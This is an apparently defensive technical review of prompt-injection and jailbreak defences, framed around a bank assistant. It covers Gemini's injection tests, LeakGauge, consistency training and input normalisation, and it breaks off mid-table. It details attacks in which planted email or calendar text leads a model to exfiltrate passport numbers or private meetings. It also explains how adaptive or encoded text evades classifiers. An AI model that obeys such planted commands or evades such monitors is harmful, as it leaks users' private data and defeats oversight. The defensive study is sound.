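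| Detector | Threshold | Attacks missed | Clean documents blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.028 | 69.3% | 39.7% | 109% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | Almost 1 | 99.3% | 1% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.004 | 69.3% | 14.5% | 84% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.013 | 96.0% | 1% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | Original | 80.5% | 0.1% | 81% |

Resetting ProtectAI-v2's threshold reduced the clean documents it blocked from about 309 to 8, but raised the attacks it missed from 104 to 149 out of 150. Blocking documents at random would have done about as well at either setting. The detector's AUROC was 0.42, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it needs different training.

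The judge missed 80.5% of the hijacks partly because of its threshold. A detector with its AUROC of 0.91 must have some threshold at which the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to no more than about 43%. Biswas did not report the judge's miss rate at any other threshold, and even the threshold with the lowest total might block too many harmless documents for a bank to accept. To find out, the bank would need to choose a threshold using one set of clean documents and attacks that resemble its own traffic, then measure the errors on another set.

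## Gemini's defences against text that seeks private data

The Google DeepMind report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, May 2025) compares a classifier that reads the suspect text with a detector that instead checks whether the user asked for what the main model is about to do. The main model and separate classifiers protect the same private data. The attacker's text follows the data in the model's input and leaves them unchanged, as a suffix would, but it sits in a separate document and contains commands.

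### The scenario and the measure of success

Each test began with a synthetic conversation between Gemini and a user that included a passport number, a social security number or a password reset token. The user then asked Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation that contained the attacker's text. The attack succeeded only if Gemini called a function that emailed the correct number or token to the attacker or put it in the description of a shared calendar event that the attacker could read. If Gemini only printed the call as text, the attack failed.

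The attacker knew neither the private data nor the conversation, so one text had to work on many users. Shi and colleagues used three automated searches that repeatedly revised a text according to how Gemini responded. They tried the resulting texts on 500 new conversations and reported the success rate of the best one. For fixed attacks, they ran the search on Gemini without a defence and added the defence afterwards, while for adaptive attacks they had the defence in place during the search.

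Gemini 2.0 Flash was easy to attack when it had no defences. In each of 12 combinations of data type, function and text format, at least one search found a text that succeeded more than 70% of the time, and a highly successful text cost less than $10 to find. These rates are for the model alone, without the other protections in Google's products, and assume that Gemini would always open the attacker's email or invitation.

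A similar attack worked on the real product. The Hacker News, in *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026), reported that the security company Miggo had used a calendar invitation to make Gemini copy a user's private meetings into a new event. The attacker could read that event in many companies' calendars. The user only had to ask Gemini about their schedule. The flaw has since been fixed.

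### Eight defences compared

Shi and colleagues compared eight defences on Gemini 2.0 in the scenario where the attacker tried to obtain a passport number through the calendar. The table gives the highest success rate from the three searches. The last column comes from earlier tests in which Gemini 1.5 models summarised 1,000 harmless spam emails in response to ten different requests.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Effect on harmless emails |
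|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | | |
| Examples | Describes injections to the model before it sees the retrieved text | 67.6% | 98.4% | No clear loss of quality |
| Spotlighting | Inserts markers throughout the retrieved text and tells the model to distrust it | 75.2% | 82.4% | No clear loss of quality |
| Paraphrasing | Uses another model to reword the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% | No clear loss of quality |
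| Warning | Tells the model after the retrieved text not to expose private data | 5.8% | 10.8% | No figure |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 99.8% | 75.0% | 1% blocked, by design |
| Self-reflection | Asks the main model whether there is an injection | 44.2% | 66.2% | 0–2% blocked |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Asks a separate model that reads the retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% | 31.1–82.1% blocked |
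| User-instruction classifier | Asks a separate model that does not read the retrieved text | 0.4% | 3.0% | No figure |

Two defences had lower attack success rates against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. Shi and colleagues suspect that these defences gave the search poor feedback without making the model much safer. An attacker who knows about a defence can still use a text found without it, so the higher of the two rates is the better guide. For the retrieved-data classifier, that is the 68.2% rate for fixed attacks rather than the 14.8% rate for adaptive ones.

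The false positive rates come from older models, so they call for similar caution. On Gemini 1.5, self-reflection blocked almost no harmless emails and detected most attacks that would have succeeded, but on Gemini 2.0 it let many attacks through. Its detection rate also ranged from 22.8% to 81.6% depending on which of three descriptions of prompt injection was used, so a company would have to test its own wording on the model it uses.

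The warning's position may explain much of its success. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, a description of prompt injection in the system prompt barely changed the success rate of one search, from 98.4% to 98.2%. Placing the same description after the retrieved email lowered the rate to 63.4%, and placing a single example there lowered it to 19.8%. However, putting these instructions at the end reduced the quality score for summaries of harmless emails from 0.29 to as low as 0.12. The warning in the table could have a similar effect, and it could also stop a bank's assistant from sending Dana Holt her own account details when she asks for them.

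### A classifier that reads the hostile text

The retrieved-data classifier asks a separate language model whether its input contains a prompt injection. It then compares the probabilities that the model would answer "yes" or "no", and flags the input if

P(yes) > P(no).

The defence would flag an input with probabilities of 0.30 for "yes" and 0.25 for "no", for example, even though "yes" is only slightly more likely. Shi and colleagues suggest setting a threshold to control false positives but did not test one.

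Because the classifier reads the retrieved text, it could detect a hidden command even when Gemini's resulting action looks ordinary. If it reads only the prompt, it can run at the same time as the main model and add little delay. But the attacker's text can also contain commands or false claims aimed at the classifier.

In the tests on Gemini 1.5 Flash, the classifier flagged 82.1% of the harmless emails but only 63.6% of the attack texts from one search and 71.1% of those from another. Blocking 82.1% of all texts at random would have caught more of the attacks from both searches. Shi and colleagues attribute the false positives to their use of ShieldGemma, a guard model that Google trained to find harmful content and that may also flag spam. A classifier trained on injections might do much better, so these results are weak evidence against using classifiers as a defence.

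It is also unclear how much of the prompt such a classifier should be given. Shi and colleagues suggest that their classifier might have improved if given only the retrieved email instead of the whole prompt. In their tests of self-reflection, however, the main model detected far more attacks when given the whole prompt.

### A classifier that reads only the request and the response

The user-instruction classifier receives the user's request and what Gemini proposes to do. If the user asked for a summary and Gemini tries to send an email, the classifier can detect the mismatch without identifying its cause. A sentence beside a retrieved record can influence the classifier only if Gemini repeats it or changes its action because of it.

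This largely explains why so few attacks succeeded, but the test also made attacks easier for the classifier to spot. The user always asked for a summary, so any attempt to change a calendar event looked suspicious. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may miss an attack whose goal resembles the user's. If an employee asks the bank's assistant to email Dana Holt her record, a planted instruction could change the recipient's address, and sending the email would still match the request. The bank could catch this by comparing the address with the one on file.

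The classifier offers even less protection when the employee is the attacker. It treats the user's request as trustworthy, so a request to send the record outside the bank makes that action look legitimate, and a false claim of approval could make it look more so. It also isn't designed to find sensitive data, so if the user asked for a summary, it would have no basis for flagging one that repeats an account number.

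An attacker can still reach the classifier indirectly by making Gemini put hostile text into the proposed action, which the classifier reads. This is harder because the same text has to manipulate Gemini and then the classifier. An operator can make it harder still by redacting the action's contents before the check.

Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the classifier blocks legitimate actions. For instance, a request to prepare for a meeting might require Gemini to open several files the user never mentioned. The success rates of 0.4% and 3.0% therefore do not show whether an assistant would remain useful with the classifier.

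### What adversarial training changed

Google also trained Gemini 2.5 to recognise and ignore injected commands. The researchers generated thousands of successful attacks on varied conversations and paired each with a response that carried out only the user's request. They produced these responses by running Gemini with the warning, then used the user-instruction classifier to discard any that still followed the attacker's commands. They trained the model to imitate the remaining responses and also used reinforcement learning, which rewards desired behaviour. Unlike consistency training, this method does not require the model to give the same answer with and without the added text.

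The table compares the success of adaptive attacks seeking a passport number. The training included the email function but not the calendar function.

| Search | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, which writes prose | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic, which writes prose | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search, which adds random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

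Shi and colleagues report that the attacks' success rate fell by about 47% on average. That figure matches the fall in percentage points, from 89.4% to 42.1%. But an attacker would choose the best search, and for the calendar its success rate fell by only 5.4 points. The training helped most against random tokens and much less against readable prose, which is closer to what an employee or outsider would write by hand. Gemini 2.5 also differed from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training.

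Testing with fixed attacks would have made Gemini 2.5 look far more secure. A separate set of 1,799 prompts written to attack Gemini 2.0 had a success rate of 92% on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind (2025) called Gemini 2.5 its most secure model family. Both sets of results are consistent with that description, but a company relying on it might expect more protection than the 94.6% result implies.

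Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 reduced the success rate of the strongest calendar attack from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the warning, the rate on Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%. Most of the protection in this scenario therefore seems to come from the warning. With 500 conversations, the difference between the two models is unlikely to be due to which conversations happened to be chosen. But each rate depends on the best attack text found in one search, and a luckier search might have erased the difference.

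Google has since replaced these models and does not appear to have published comparable success rates for later ones. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes a newer system that includes both kinds of check. Classifiers scan emails, files and web pages before they reach the part of Gemini that plans its actions, and a separate agent evaluates the actions Gemini proposes. Because no detector catches every injection, fixed rules outside the model also limit which web addresses Gemini can open or send information to, though data could still leak through routes the rules don't cover.

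### LeakGauge and the model's own probabilities

*The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, August 2026) describes LeakGauge, a detector that estimates whether a user is trying to extract hidden text, such as the system prompt or retrieved documents. It makes this estimate before the main model answers, using that model's token probabilities instead of asking a model for a verdict.

LeakGauge adds its own suffix to the input, a sentence in which the model announces that it will disclose the hidden text. The model doesn't write this sentence. It processes the sentence along with the input and calculates how probable each token was. For input *x* and a sentence with tokens *z*₁ … *z*_T, LeakGauge records

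ℓₜ = log P(*z*ₜ | *x*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₜ₋₁).

In an invented example, the word "give" has a probability of 0.02 after an ordinary question and 0.40 after an attempt to extract the system prompt. The system records the natural logarithms of these probabilities, −3.9 and −0.9. A small neural network, trained on labelled attacks and harmless questions, converts the values for the whole sentence into a risk score between 0 and 1. The sentence is a suffix, so it does not affect the model's calculations for the input. If the score is low, the system can drop the sentence and reuse those calculations to write the answer.

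Zhang and colleagues tested LeakGauge on 11 open models. When both the attacks and the hidden text were new, its AUROC was between 0.944 and 0.999. In the tests on system prompts, replacing the added sentence with a remark about planning a weekend trip reduced the AUROC by an average of 0.178, so the sentence's meaning matters.

In a comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, each detector's threshold was set to flag 5% of harmless questions. LeakGauge caught 96.3% of attacks from a collection it had not trained on. Prompt Guard 2 caught 33.3% as released and 85.4% after further training on the attacks used to train LeakGauge. LeakGauge added 10.34 milliseconds per request, compared with 5.23 for Prompt Guard 2 and 2,155 for a language-model judge that ran on a remote server. LeakGauge's neural network has fewer than 500 parameters, but it needs the main model's probabilities for the input, which a bank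 using another company's closed model may not be able to get. A network trained on one model often works poorly on another.

Most of the harmless inputs were ordinary factual questions, which are easy to tell from requests for hidden text. Zhang and colleagues also wrote 550 harmless requests that resembled attacks, such as asking the model to reproduce a pasted email exactly. LeakGauge wrongly flagged 5.6% of these on Llama-3.1-8B and 22.2% on GLM-5.2, a much larger model. Adding a sentence stating that the user was asking for the system prompt changed these rates to 8.9% and 9.6%, and helped LeakGauge catch more attacks on both models. Bank employees often ask for exact copies of text, so these rates are probably a better guide for the bank than the 5% in the main comparison.

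LeakGauge would be most useful against someone trying to make the bank's assistant reveal records that the system had loaded. It would be less useful against the employee, who already has Dana Holt's record and so has no hidden text to extract. A separately trained version achieved an AUROC of 0.971 on instructions planted in BIPIA's documents. That test is closer to the Gemini scenario, but this version had been trained on other BIPIA documents, and Liu's comparison of injection detectors found that a detector could succeed on BIPIA but not on another benchmark.

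### When two checks fail together

The Gemini results provide little evidence about whether the main model and a classifier miss the same attacks. An attack had to get past both, but the best attacks on the undefended model succeeded almost every time. When one check nearly always fails, the rate at which both miss an attack is almost the same as the other check's miss rate, whether or not their failures are related. To learn more, researchers would have to pair a classifier with a model that often resists the attack and record both results for each conversation.

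LeakGauge provides a more direct test. Zhang and colleagues built two probes on the same model, using the same kind of training data but different added sentences. The system blocked an input if either probe flagged it. The researchers attacked the probes with suffixes computed using full knowledge of the model and of each probe they targeted.

| Goal of the attack | Probes in use | Leaked before any check | Leaks caught | Leaked and passed |
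|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak only | One | 46.9% | 78.2% | 10.2% |
| Leak and pass probe 1 | Probe 1 | 29.9% | 8.0% | 27.5% |
| Leak and pass probe 1 | Both | 29.9% | 97.6% | 0.7% |
| Leak and pass both | Both | 24.0% | 75.5% | 5.9% |

Probe 2 caught about 97% of the leaks that had passed probe 1, despite sharing its model and input. Two checks with so much in common can therefore fail separately when an attacker targets only one of them. When the attack targeted both, leaks passed about eight times as often, so the protection depended partly on the attacker not knowing about probe 2. Even then, leaks passed much less often than with one probe. Zhang and colleagues caution that attackers who keep adapting might do better. An employee would lack the access that these attacks required.

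Checks built on different models can also fail together. Yang found correlated misses among judges from different vendors. Alotaibi and Ahmed expected a shared model to explain why their safeguards missed the same attacks, but 71% of the association was accounted for by how hard it was to get each harmful behaviour from the undefended model. The rest was no larger than the variation between repeated attacks. They did not rule out an effect of the shared model, because they never tested the same safeguards on different models. Yang's similar analysis did not settle the cause either.

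Two unrelated checks can miss the same records simply because those records are hard. Suppose each check misses 2% of 500 easy records and 38% of 500 hard ones, or 200 of the 1,000 records (20%). If their misses were independent across all the records, both checks would miss about 40 records. If their misses are independent only within each group, both miss about 72, nearly all of them hard. Buying the second check from another company would not remove this overlap if the same records were hard for both companies' models.

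The text a classifier reads may matter more than whether it uses a model separate from Gemini. Both classifiers used a separate model, but the best fixed attack succeeded 68.2% of the time against the retrieved-data classifier and 0.4% of the time against the user-instruction classifier. This gap probably overstates the benefit of not reading the hostile text, because the classifiers also differed in other ways and ShieldGemma was a poor fit for the task. Some benefit is still plausible, because text that misleads Gemini can also mislead any classifier that reads it.

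Gemini 2.5 and the user-instruction classifier may also miss the same attacks, because the classifier helped choose the safe responses that Gemini 2.5 learned from. If the classifier missed some attacks because they resembled the user's request, Gemini may have learned to carry them out, and the classifier would then probably approve the resulting actions. Shi and colleagues tested the classifier only with Gemini 2.0, so they have no evidence on how often this happens.

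## Training a model to answer as if the added text were absent

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that had worked, paired with safe responses. Consistency training starts instead from a prompt that the model already handles well. Developers record the model's answer to this prompt, add text around it, and train the model to give the same answer to the longer prompt. A model that refuses a plain request for dangerous instructions would learn to refuse the same request when it is part of a story.

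The method strengthens the main model's refusals without adding a detector. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied it to jailbreaks and to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with what the user seems to believe. They compared a version that matches the model's answers with one that matches its internal activations.

### Matching the answer

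The output-matching version, called bias-augmented consistency training, comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues. Let *c* be the clean prompt and *w* the wrapped prompt, which is *c* plus the added text. Before training, the model answers *c* with the tokens *y*₁ … *y*_T. Training then reduces the cross-entropy loss

L_output = −Σ log *P*(*y*ₜ | *w*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁), summed over *t* = 1 … *T*,

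where *P* is the probability that the model in training gives to each token of the recorded answer after reading the wrapped prompt and the answer so far.

Suppose the clean prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the wrapped prompt adds a remark before the question saying that the answer must be Sydney. The model answers the clean prompt with "Canberra", treated here as one token. If the remark lowers the probability of "Canberra" to 0.40, the loss is −ln 0.40 = 0.92. Raising the probability to 0.95 would reduce the loss to 0.05. Nobody has to write the target answer, because training uses the model's own answer to the clean prompt. But if that answer had been "Sydney", training would have reinforced the mistake.

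### Matching the activations

Irpan and colleagues introduced activation consistency training, which reduces

L_activation = average over *t* and *l* of ‖*h*(*w*, *t*, *l*) − sg[*h*₀(*c*, *t*, *l*)]‖².

Here *h*(*w*, *t*, *l*) is the list of numbers that represents token *t* after layer *l* when the model in training processes the wrapped prompt. *h*₀(*c*, *t*, *l*) is the same list for the clean prompt, taken from the model before this training. The bars with the exponent denote the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The stop-gradient, sg, keeps the clean values fixed, so training can only move the wrapped values towards them. The average is over every layer and every token in the longest ending that the two prompts share.

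In the Australian example, that ending is the question itself. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but if a token had only two, (1.0, 2.0) in the clean prompt and (1.5, 1.0) in the wrapped one, it would contribute 0.5² + 1.0² = 1.25 to the average.

To check that the idea could work, Irpan and colleagues copied the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, while it processed wrapped prompts. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion on 86% of questions, up from 49%. Copying the activations at a single layer raised the rate only to 65%.

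Activation matching suits prefixes better than suffixes. In most chat models, a suffix leaves the question's activations unchanged, so training has no difference to remove there. The prompts also share the closing markers after the suffix, but these give the method much less to train on. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that activation matching is less effective against jailbreaks that add text at the end, although it still reduced them. Output matching compares answers, so it can use the whole effect of the added text wherever that text appears.

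### Why the targets come from the current model

Developers could save work by training a model on existing answers written by experts or an older model. Irpan and colleagues warn that if the rules on what to refuse have since changed, the new model learns the old rules, and that answers from a weaker model can make the new model worse.

The sycophancy experiment supports the concern about weaker answers. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 90.3% to 66.4%. Training it on its own answers lowered the score only to 89.1%.

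The jailbreak experiment gave a less clear result. When Gemini 2.5 Flash learned from refusals by Gemini 2.0 Flash, it answered 87.5% of the harmless requests in one test, compared with 73.1% when it learned from its own refusals. But more attacks also succeeded, so the older model's answers may have produced a weaker defence with fewer side effects. Irpan and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash may not have been outdated enough to do much damage.

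Outdated rules are probably the bigger worry for a bank. When the bank changes who may receive customer records, stored refusals still reflect the old policy. Newly generated answers reflect the new policy only if the model already follows it on prompts without the added text.

### Fewer successful attacks and more refusals

Irpan and colleagues trained four open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini's step-by-step reasoning switched off. They wrapped harmful requests from HarmBench in role-play, prefixes, suffixes or long lists of harmless requests. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the clean request and complied with the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

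The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. ClearHarm supplied 1,068 attack prompts and WildGuardTest supplied 2,040. The harmless requests, 86 from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak, resemble harmful ones.

| Training | Attacks succeeding, ClearHarm | Attacks succeeding, WildGuardTest | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Harmless requests refused, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 10.5% | 1.9% |
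| Output matching | 2.9% | 8.4% | 22.1% | 26.9% |
| Activation matching | 52.2% | 24.0% | 18.6% | 4.8% |
| Preference training | 3.5% | 8.1% | 16.3% | 36.2% |
| Older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 12.5% |

Preference training uses the same pairs, but also pushes the model away from the answer it gave to the wrapped prompt.

Output matching stopped most of the attacks, but Gemini then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues later describe the effect on the model's willingness to follow instructions as small, which does not fit these figures. They note that some other training settings gave a milder defence with fewer refusals, and they expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would help, but they did not test this. The effect on refusals also depended on the model. On Gemma 3 27B, output matching reduced successful ClearHarm attacks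 from 76.4% to 11.0%. The refusal rate did not change on XSTest but rose from 2.9% to 10.6% on WildJailbreak.

Ordinary users would see fewer wrongful refusals than these tests suggest, because most of their requests do not look harmful. This might not be true for a bank's employees, since a proper request for a customer's record can look almost the same as an improper one.

The attacks included some types absent from training, but none adapted to the trained model. In Google's own tests, Gemini 2.5 also looked much safer against fixed attacks than against adaptive ones.

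Matching activations has a different effect from matching outputs, not just a weaker one. In Gemma 3 4B, output matching moved the clean and wrapped activations further apart, while activation matching hardly changed the output loss. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, using both did no better than output matching alone.

### Learning from the answers the model gives now

Output matching shows the model good answers but never corrects the bad ones it would currently write. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, published in May, have the model answer the wrapped prompt afresh at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model reads the clean prompt and scores each token of that answer. The training signal for a token is

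*δ*ₜ = log *P*(*y*ₜ | *w*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁) − log *P*₀(*y*ₜ | *c*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *P* is now the model in training, *P*₀ is the frozen copy, and *y* is the new answer. Averaged over the model's own answers, this gives the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model has strayed from the copy.

If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.60 after the user's remark and the copy gives it 0.01 without the remark, *δ* is ln 60, or 4.1. Training then makes "Sydney" less likely. The probabilities for "Canberra" are 0.40 and 0.98, so *δ* is −0.9 and training makes it more likely.

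Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests, each set in one role-play or invented scenario. Output matching and on-policy training worked about equally well against fixed attacks on new requests, cutting success rates from 32–38% to 0–4%. They then trained another language model to attack each defended model. The attacker had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 new requests, and a request counts as broken in the table if any attempt worked.

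| Model | No training | Output matching | On-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0% | 0% |

These figures come from the paper's most detailed results. Elsewhere, Han and colleagues give conflicting rates for output matching, including a statement that the attacker broke 87% of the requests.

On-policy training performed well, but the test used only 83 requests, so the true rate could be as high as 4.4% even though the observed rate was zero. The attacker also started from examples of the role-play and scenarios used in training, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of added text.

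The zero for output matching on gpt-oss-20b came with a fall in the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 90.6% to 6.8%. A model that can no longer solve problems may also fail to give usable harmful instructions, so the zero is less impressive than it looks. On-policy training left the MATH-500 score at 88.4%.

On-policy training also damaged some abilities, despite the paper's title. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 80.8% to 59.2% on MATH-500 and from 57.1% to 37.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Han and colleagues write that output matching made gpt-oss-20b refuse many more harmless requests, but they report no refusal rate for either method in their jailbreak results.

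The comparison may also be unfair to output matching. Han and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high for output matching, which changes the model much more at each step, and a different number of passes through the data. Those settings could have caused some of the damage. The results still give good reason to try on-policy training, provided that developers measure what else the model loses.

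### A much weaker result on jailbreaks

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, June 2026) added two more quantities to match: the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it, and the state inside the part of each layer that processes tokens separately.

They could not reproduce the large benefit of output matching. The success rate on ClearHarm went from 49% to 51% on Gemma 3 27B, which Irpan and colleagues had also trained, and from 35% to 36% on average over five models.

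Lighter training may explain the difference. Gautam and colleagues trained a small add-on to the model for 500 steps, using examples from the 164 of 400 requests that passed their filter for Gemma 3 27B. The number of examples cannot be the whole explanation, because Han and colleagues got large reductions from 100 requests. A developer cannot assume that a training run will match Gemini's 2.9% without testing it.

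Matching attention worked better on Gemma 3 27B, reducing the success rate on ClearHarm to 24%. On Qwen3-4B, however, it raised the rate from 6% to 27%. That model refused almost everything before training, so the rate could fall only slightly but could rise a lot.

### Does attention to the added text cause compliance?

Gautam and colleagues hypothesized that jailbreaks work because the words of the harmful request attend too much to the wrapper around them, which makes the model more likely to comply. If so, the shift in attention towards the wrapper should be larger when the model complies than when it refuses.

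They put four kinds of jailbreak wrapper, and harmless wrappers for comparison, around requests that each of three models refused when unwrapped. The jailbreak wrappers drew the model's attention away from the request, but by about as much when it refused as when it complied. Other measures, such as how widely the model spread its attention, did not distinguish refusals from compliance either.

In another experiment, the researchers kept one wrapped request fixed and sampled 100 answers from each of three models. For two of the models, a simple classifier could predict from the activations during the answer whether the model would comply. This is weak evidence about how the wrapper works, because the prompt and its activations were identical in every run, and the runs could differ only through the words sampled for the answer. By the tenth token, the last one the researchers examined, the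 model has often already begun to refuse.

Attention still plays some part. When Gautam and colleagues removed the output of selected attention heads (the units that each compute their own attention weights), the models complied with fewer harmful requests and behaved almost normally on harmless ones. Weakening those heads instead, or reducing their attention to the wrapper, had small and inconsistent effects.

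The simple hypothesis therefore does not seem to explain why one attack succeeds and another fails. A jailbreak might still require a shift in attention, even if that shift is not enough to cause one. A bank could not reliably tell whether a sentence about approval had misled the model by measuring the model's attention to it.

### When the model learns to ignore too much

Another experiment by Gautam and colleagues shows how broadly a model can generalise from a few pairs. They put biographical facts about a famous person before a question, which often made a Gemma model answer as that person. With 32 facts, it answered as harmful figures 93% of the time and as harmless ones 97% of the time. They then trained the model with output matching on 200 pairs, all with facts about Hitler.

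After this training, the model did not adopt the identity of any of the 44 people tested. Training on facts about Gandhi had the same effect. The model had evidently learned to disregard this kind of context whether or not it was dangerous. This is useful if nobody should be able to change the assistant's identity, but it is a drawback for a teacher who wants the model to speak as Marie Curie. Similarly, a bank's model trained only on false claims of approval might learn to disregard true ones.

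The position of the added text matters here too. Gautam and colleagues trained a model to respond calmly when a user kept rejecting its answers, then tested it with biographical facts about five harmful people. The training raised its average safety score from 52.6 to 62.5 out of 100 when the facts came before the question. When the same facts came after the question, the score fell from 77.8 to 48.0, a drop that testing only prefixes would have missed.

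Gautam and colleagues also argue that training for one kind of consistency can backfire where the model needs the opposite behaviour. Their main example is that the calmness training raised the success rate of harmful requests from 49% to 87%. But their appendix gives the same two figures as the share of harmful requests *refused*, which would make the model safer. One of the labels must be wrong, so the example cannot support the argument until they correct the error.

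### What training pairs for sensitive data would need

None of these experiments involved customer records or other sensitive data, so how far the method would help a bank can only be inferred. The method requires the model to answer correctly when the added text is absent. Models usually refuse a plain request for dangerous instructions, but *SSP-Bench* found that they often repeat personal data when asked for a paraphrase. Training on such answers would make the model leak more consistently. Irpan and colleagues avoided the equivalent problem by discarding every request that the model did not refuse when the added text was absent, but doing the same might leave a bank with few examples.

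A separate experiment by Han and colleagues suggests a way around this. They gave the frozen copy a relevant safety fact and trained the model to raise that fact without being given it. A bank could similarly give the copy its full policy on records and train the model to answer as the copy does. This would teach the model the policy as well as resistance to added text. But the copy should not receive facts about a particular case that the model will lack in use, such as whether a manager really approved the transfer, because the model could not learn to act on information it never sees.

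The larger obstacle is that some context should change the answer. A real approval can make it acceptable to send Dana Holt's record, and a record that really is fictional may need no protection. A model trained to ignore all such claims would also refuse legitimate requests, just as PolicyGuard blocks test keys that are truthfully labelled.

The employee's text alone cannot show whether a claim is true, so the input would need an entry from the bank's systems that the employee cannot write. The training pairs could then teach the model to follow the entry and ignore the claim.

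| Text from the employee | Entry from the bank's systems | Answer to train towards |
|---|---|---|
| Record, with a request to send it outside the bank | Real customer, no approval | Refuse |
| Same request, plus a claim of approval | Real customer, no approval | Refuse |
| Same request, plus a claim of approval | Real customer, approved for this recipient | Send |
| Same request, under a heading that calls the record invented | Real customer, no approval | Refuse |
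| Same request, under a heading that calls the record invented | Test record | Send |
| Record, with a request for a two-line internal summary | Employee may view the record | Summarise in two lines |

Ordinary consistency training would supply only the examples that end in refusal. The examples that end in sending keep the model from learning to refuse at any mention of approval. The request for a summary also matters, because the text around a record often contains legitimate instructions about length, language or format, and a model that ignored them would be of little use.

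Each claim should appear before the record, after it and on both sides, given how moving the facts affected the calmness training. Some examples should contain neutral text of the same length, so that the model does not learn to refuse whenever a prompt is long. The bank would probably use only invented customers, to keep real records out of the training data. The entry would then have to label many invented records as real, or the model might learn to recognise invented data by its style.

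Writing several hundred such examples seems feasible, since the jailbreak experiments used between about 100 and 1,330. But the bank would need a model it is allowed to train, and activation matching or on-policy training also requires access to the model's internal values or token probabilities. Before relying on the trained model, the bank should test it with new wordings and an adaptive attacker, and count how many approved transfers it refuses. Some of the training examples should contain a forged entry inside the employee's text, because an attacker who learns that the model relies on such entries will try to forge one.

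## Normalising characters, encodings and role markers

Training may teach a model to distrust a forged entry, but an operator can also normalise the text, converting it to a standard form before any model or detector reads it. This helps when an employee has disguised the data, or when an attacker has disguised a command in the added text to get past an injection detector.

### The procedure in order

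1. Replace variant forms of a character with the ordinary one. NFKC, a conversion defined in the Unicode standard, does this for full-width digits and stylised letters. It leaves alone letters from other alphabets that only look like Latin ones, so the operator needs a separate table for those.
2. Remove characters that a reader cannot see, including zero-width characters and characters that change the direction of the text.
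3. Decode known encodings, such as percent-encoding in web addresses, HTML character codes and Base64, which writes any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Then return to step 1, and repeat until a whole round changes nothing.
4. Neutralise text that imitates a system or user label, for example by marking it as quoted.
5. Run the detector on both the original text and the normalised text.

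Normalising characters comes before decoding because one invisible character inside a Base64 string can stop a program from recognising the string. The decoded text may contain full-width digits or a second encoding, so step 3 goes back to the start. The search for labels comes last because an attacker can hide a label with any of these disguises.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on AI agents that make payments, reports that one input scanner caught commands written in look-alike characters, full-width letters and HTML codes, but missed those in Base64 and percent-encoding. The paper recommends decoding the input repeatedly until it stops changing and scanning after each round, though it did not test nested encodings.

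A loop that repeatedly decodes text ends by itself for most encodings, because each decoding makes the text shorter. The exception is ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Applying it twice restores the original, so the loop would alternate between two versions forever. An operator can instead apply ROT13 once and check the result as well as the original text.

A program that decodes too readily will damage ordinary text. The name "Dana", for example, is valid Base64 but decodes to three bytes that are not readable text. The system in *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026), which searches web traffic for personal data, decodes a string as Base64 only if the string has a typical form and the result is mostly readable. It also turns plus signs into spaces where web encoding requires it. On ordinary text, that rule would remove the plus from an international phone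 number, which is one reason to keep the original text as well.

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a filter that runs each of its 93 patterns on four versions of the input, including the original. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends raising an alert when normalisation removes invisible characters, because their presence can itself be a warning sign.

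The first three steps help the detector even if the main model later receives the original text. Neutralising labels helps the main model only if the operator forwards the changed version. It also has a drawback for a bank, because transcripts of customer chats contain many legitimate lines that begin with "user" or "assistant".

### A telephone number in full-width digits

Suppose an employee pastes Dana Holt's phone number, 020 7946 0958, in full-width digits, the wide forms common in East Asian typesetting, with an invisible character in the middle. The bank's pattern rule matches groups of three, four and four ordinary digits separated by spaces.

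| Stage | Text | Does the rule match? |
|---|---|---|
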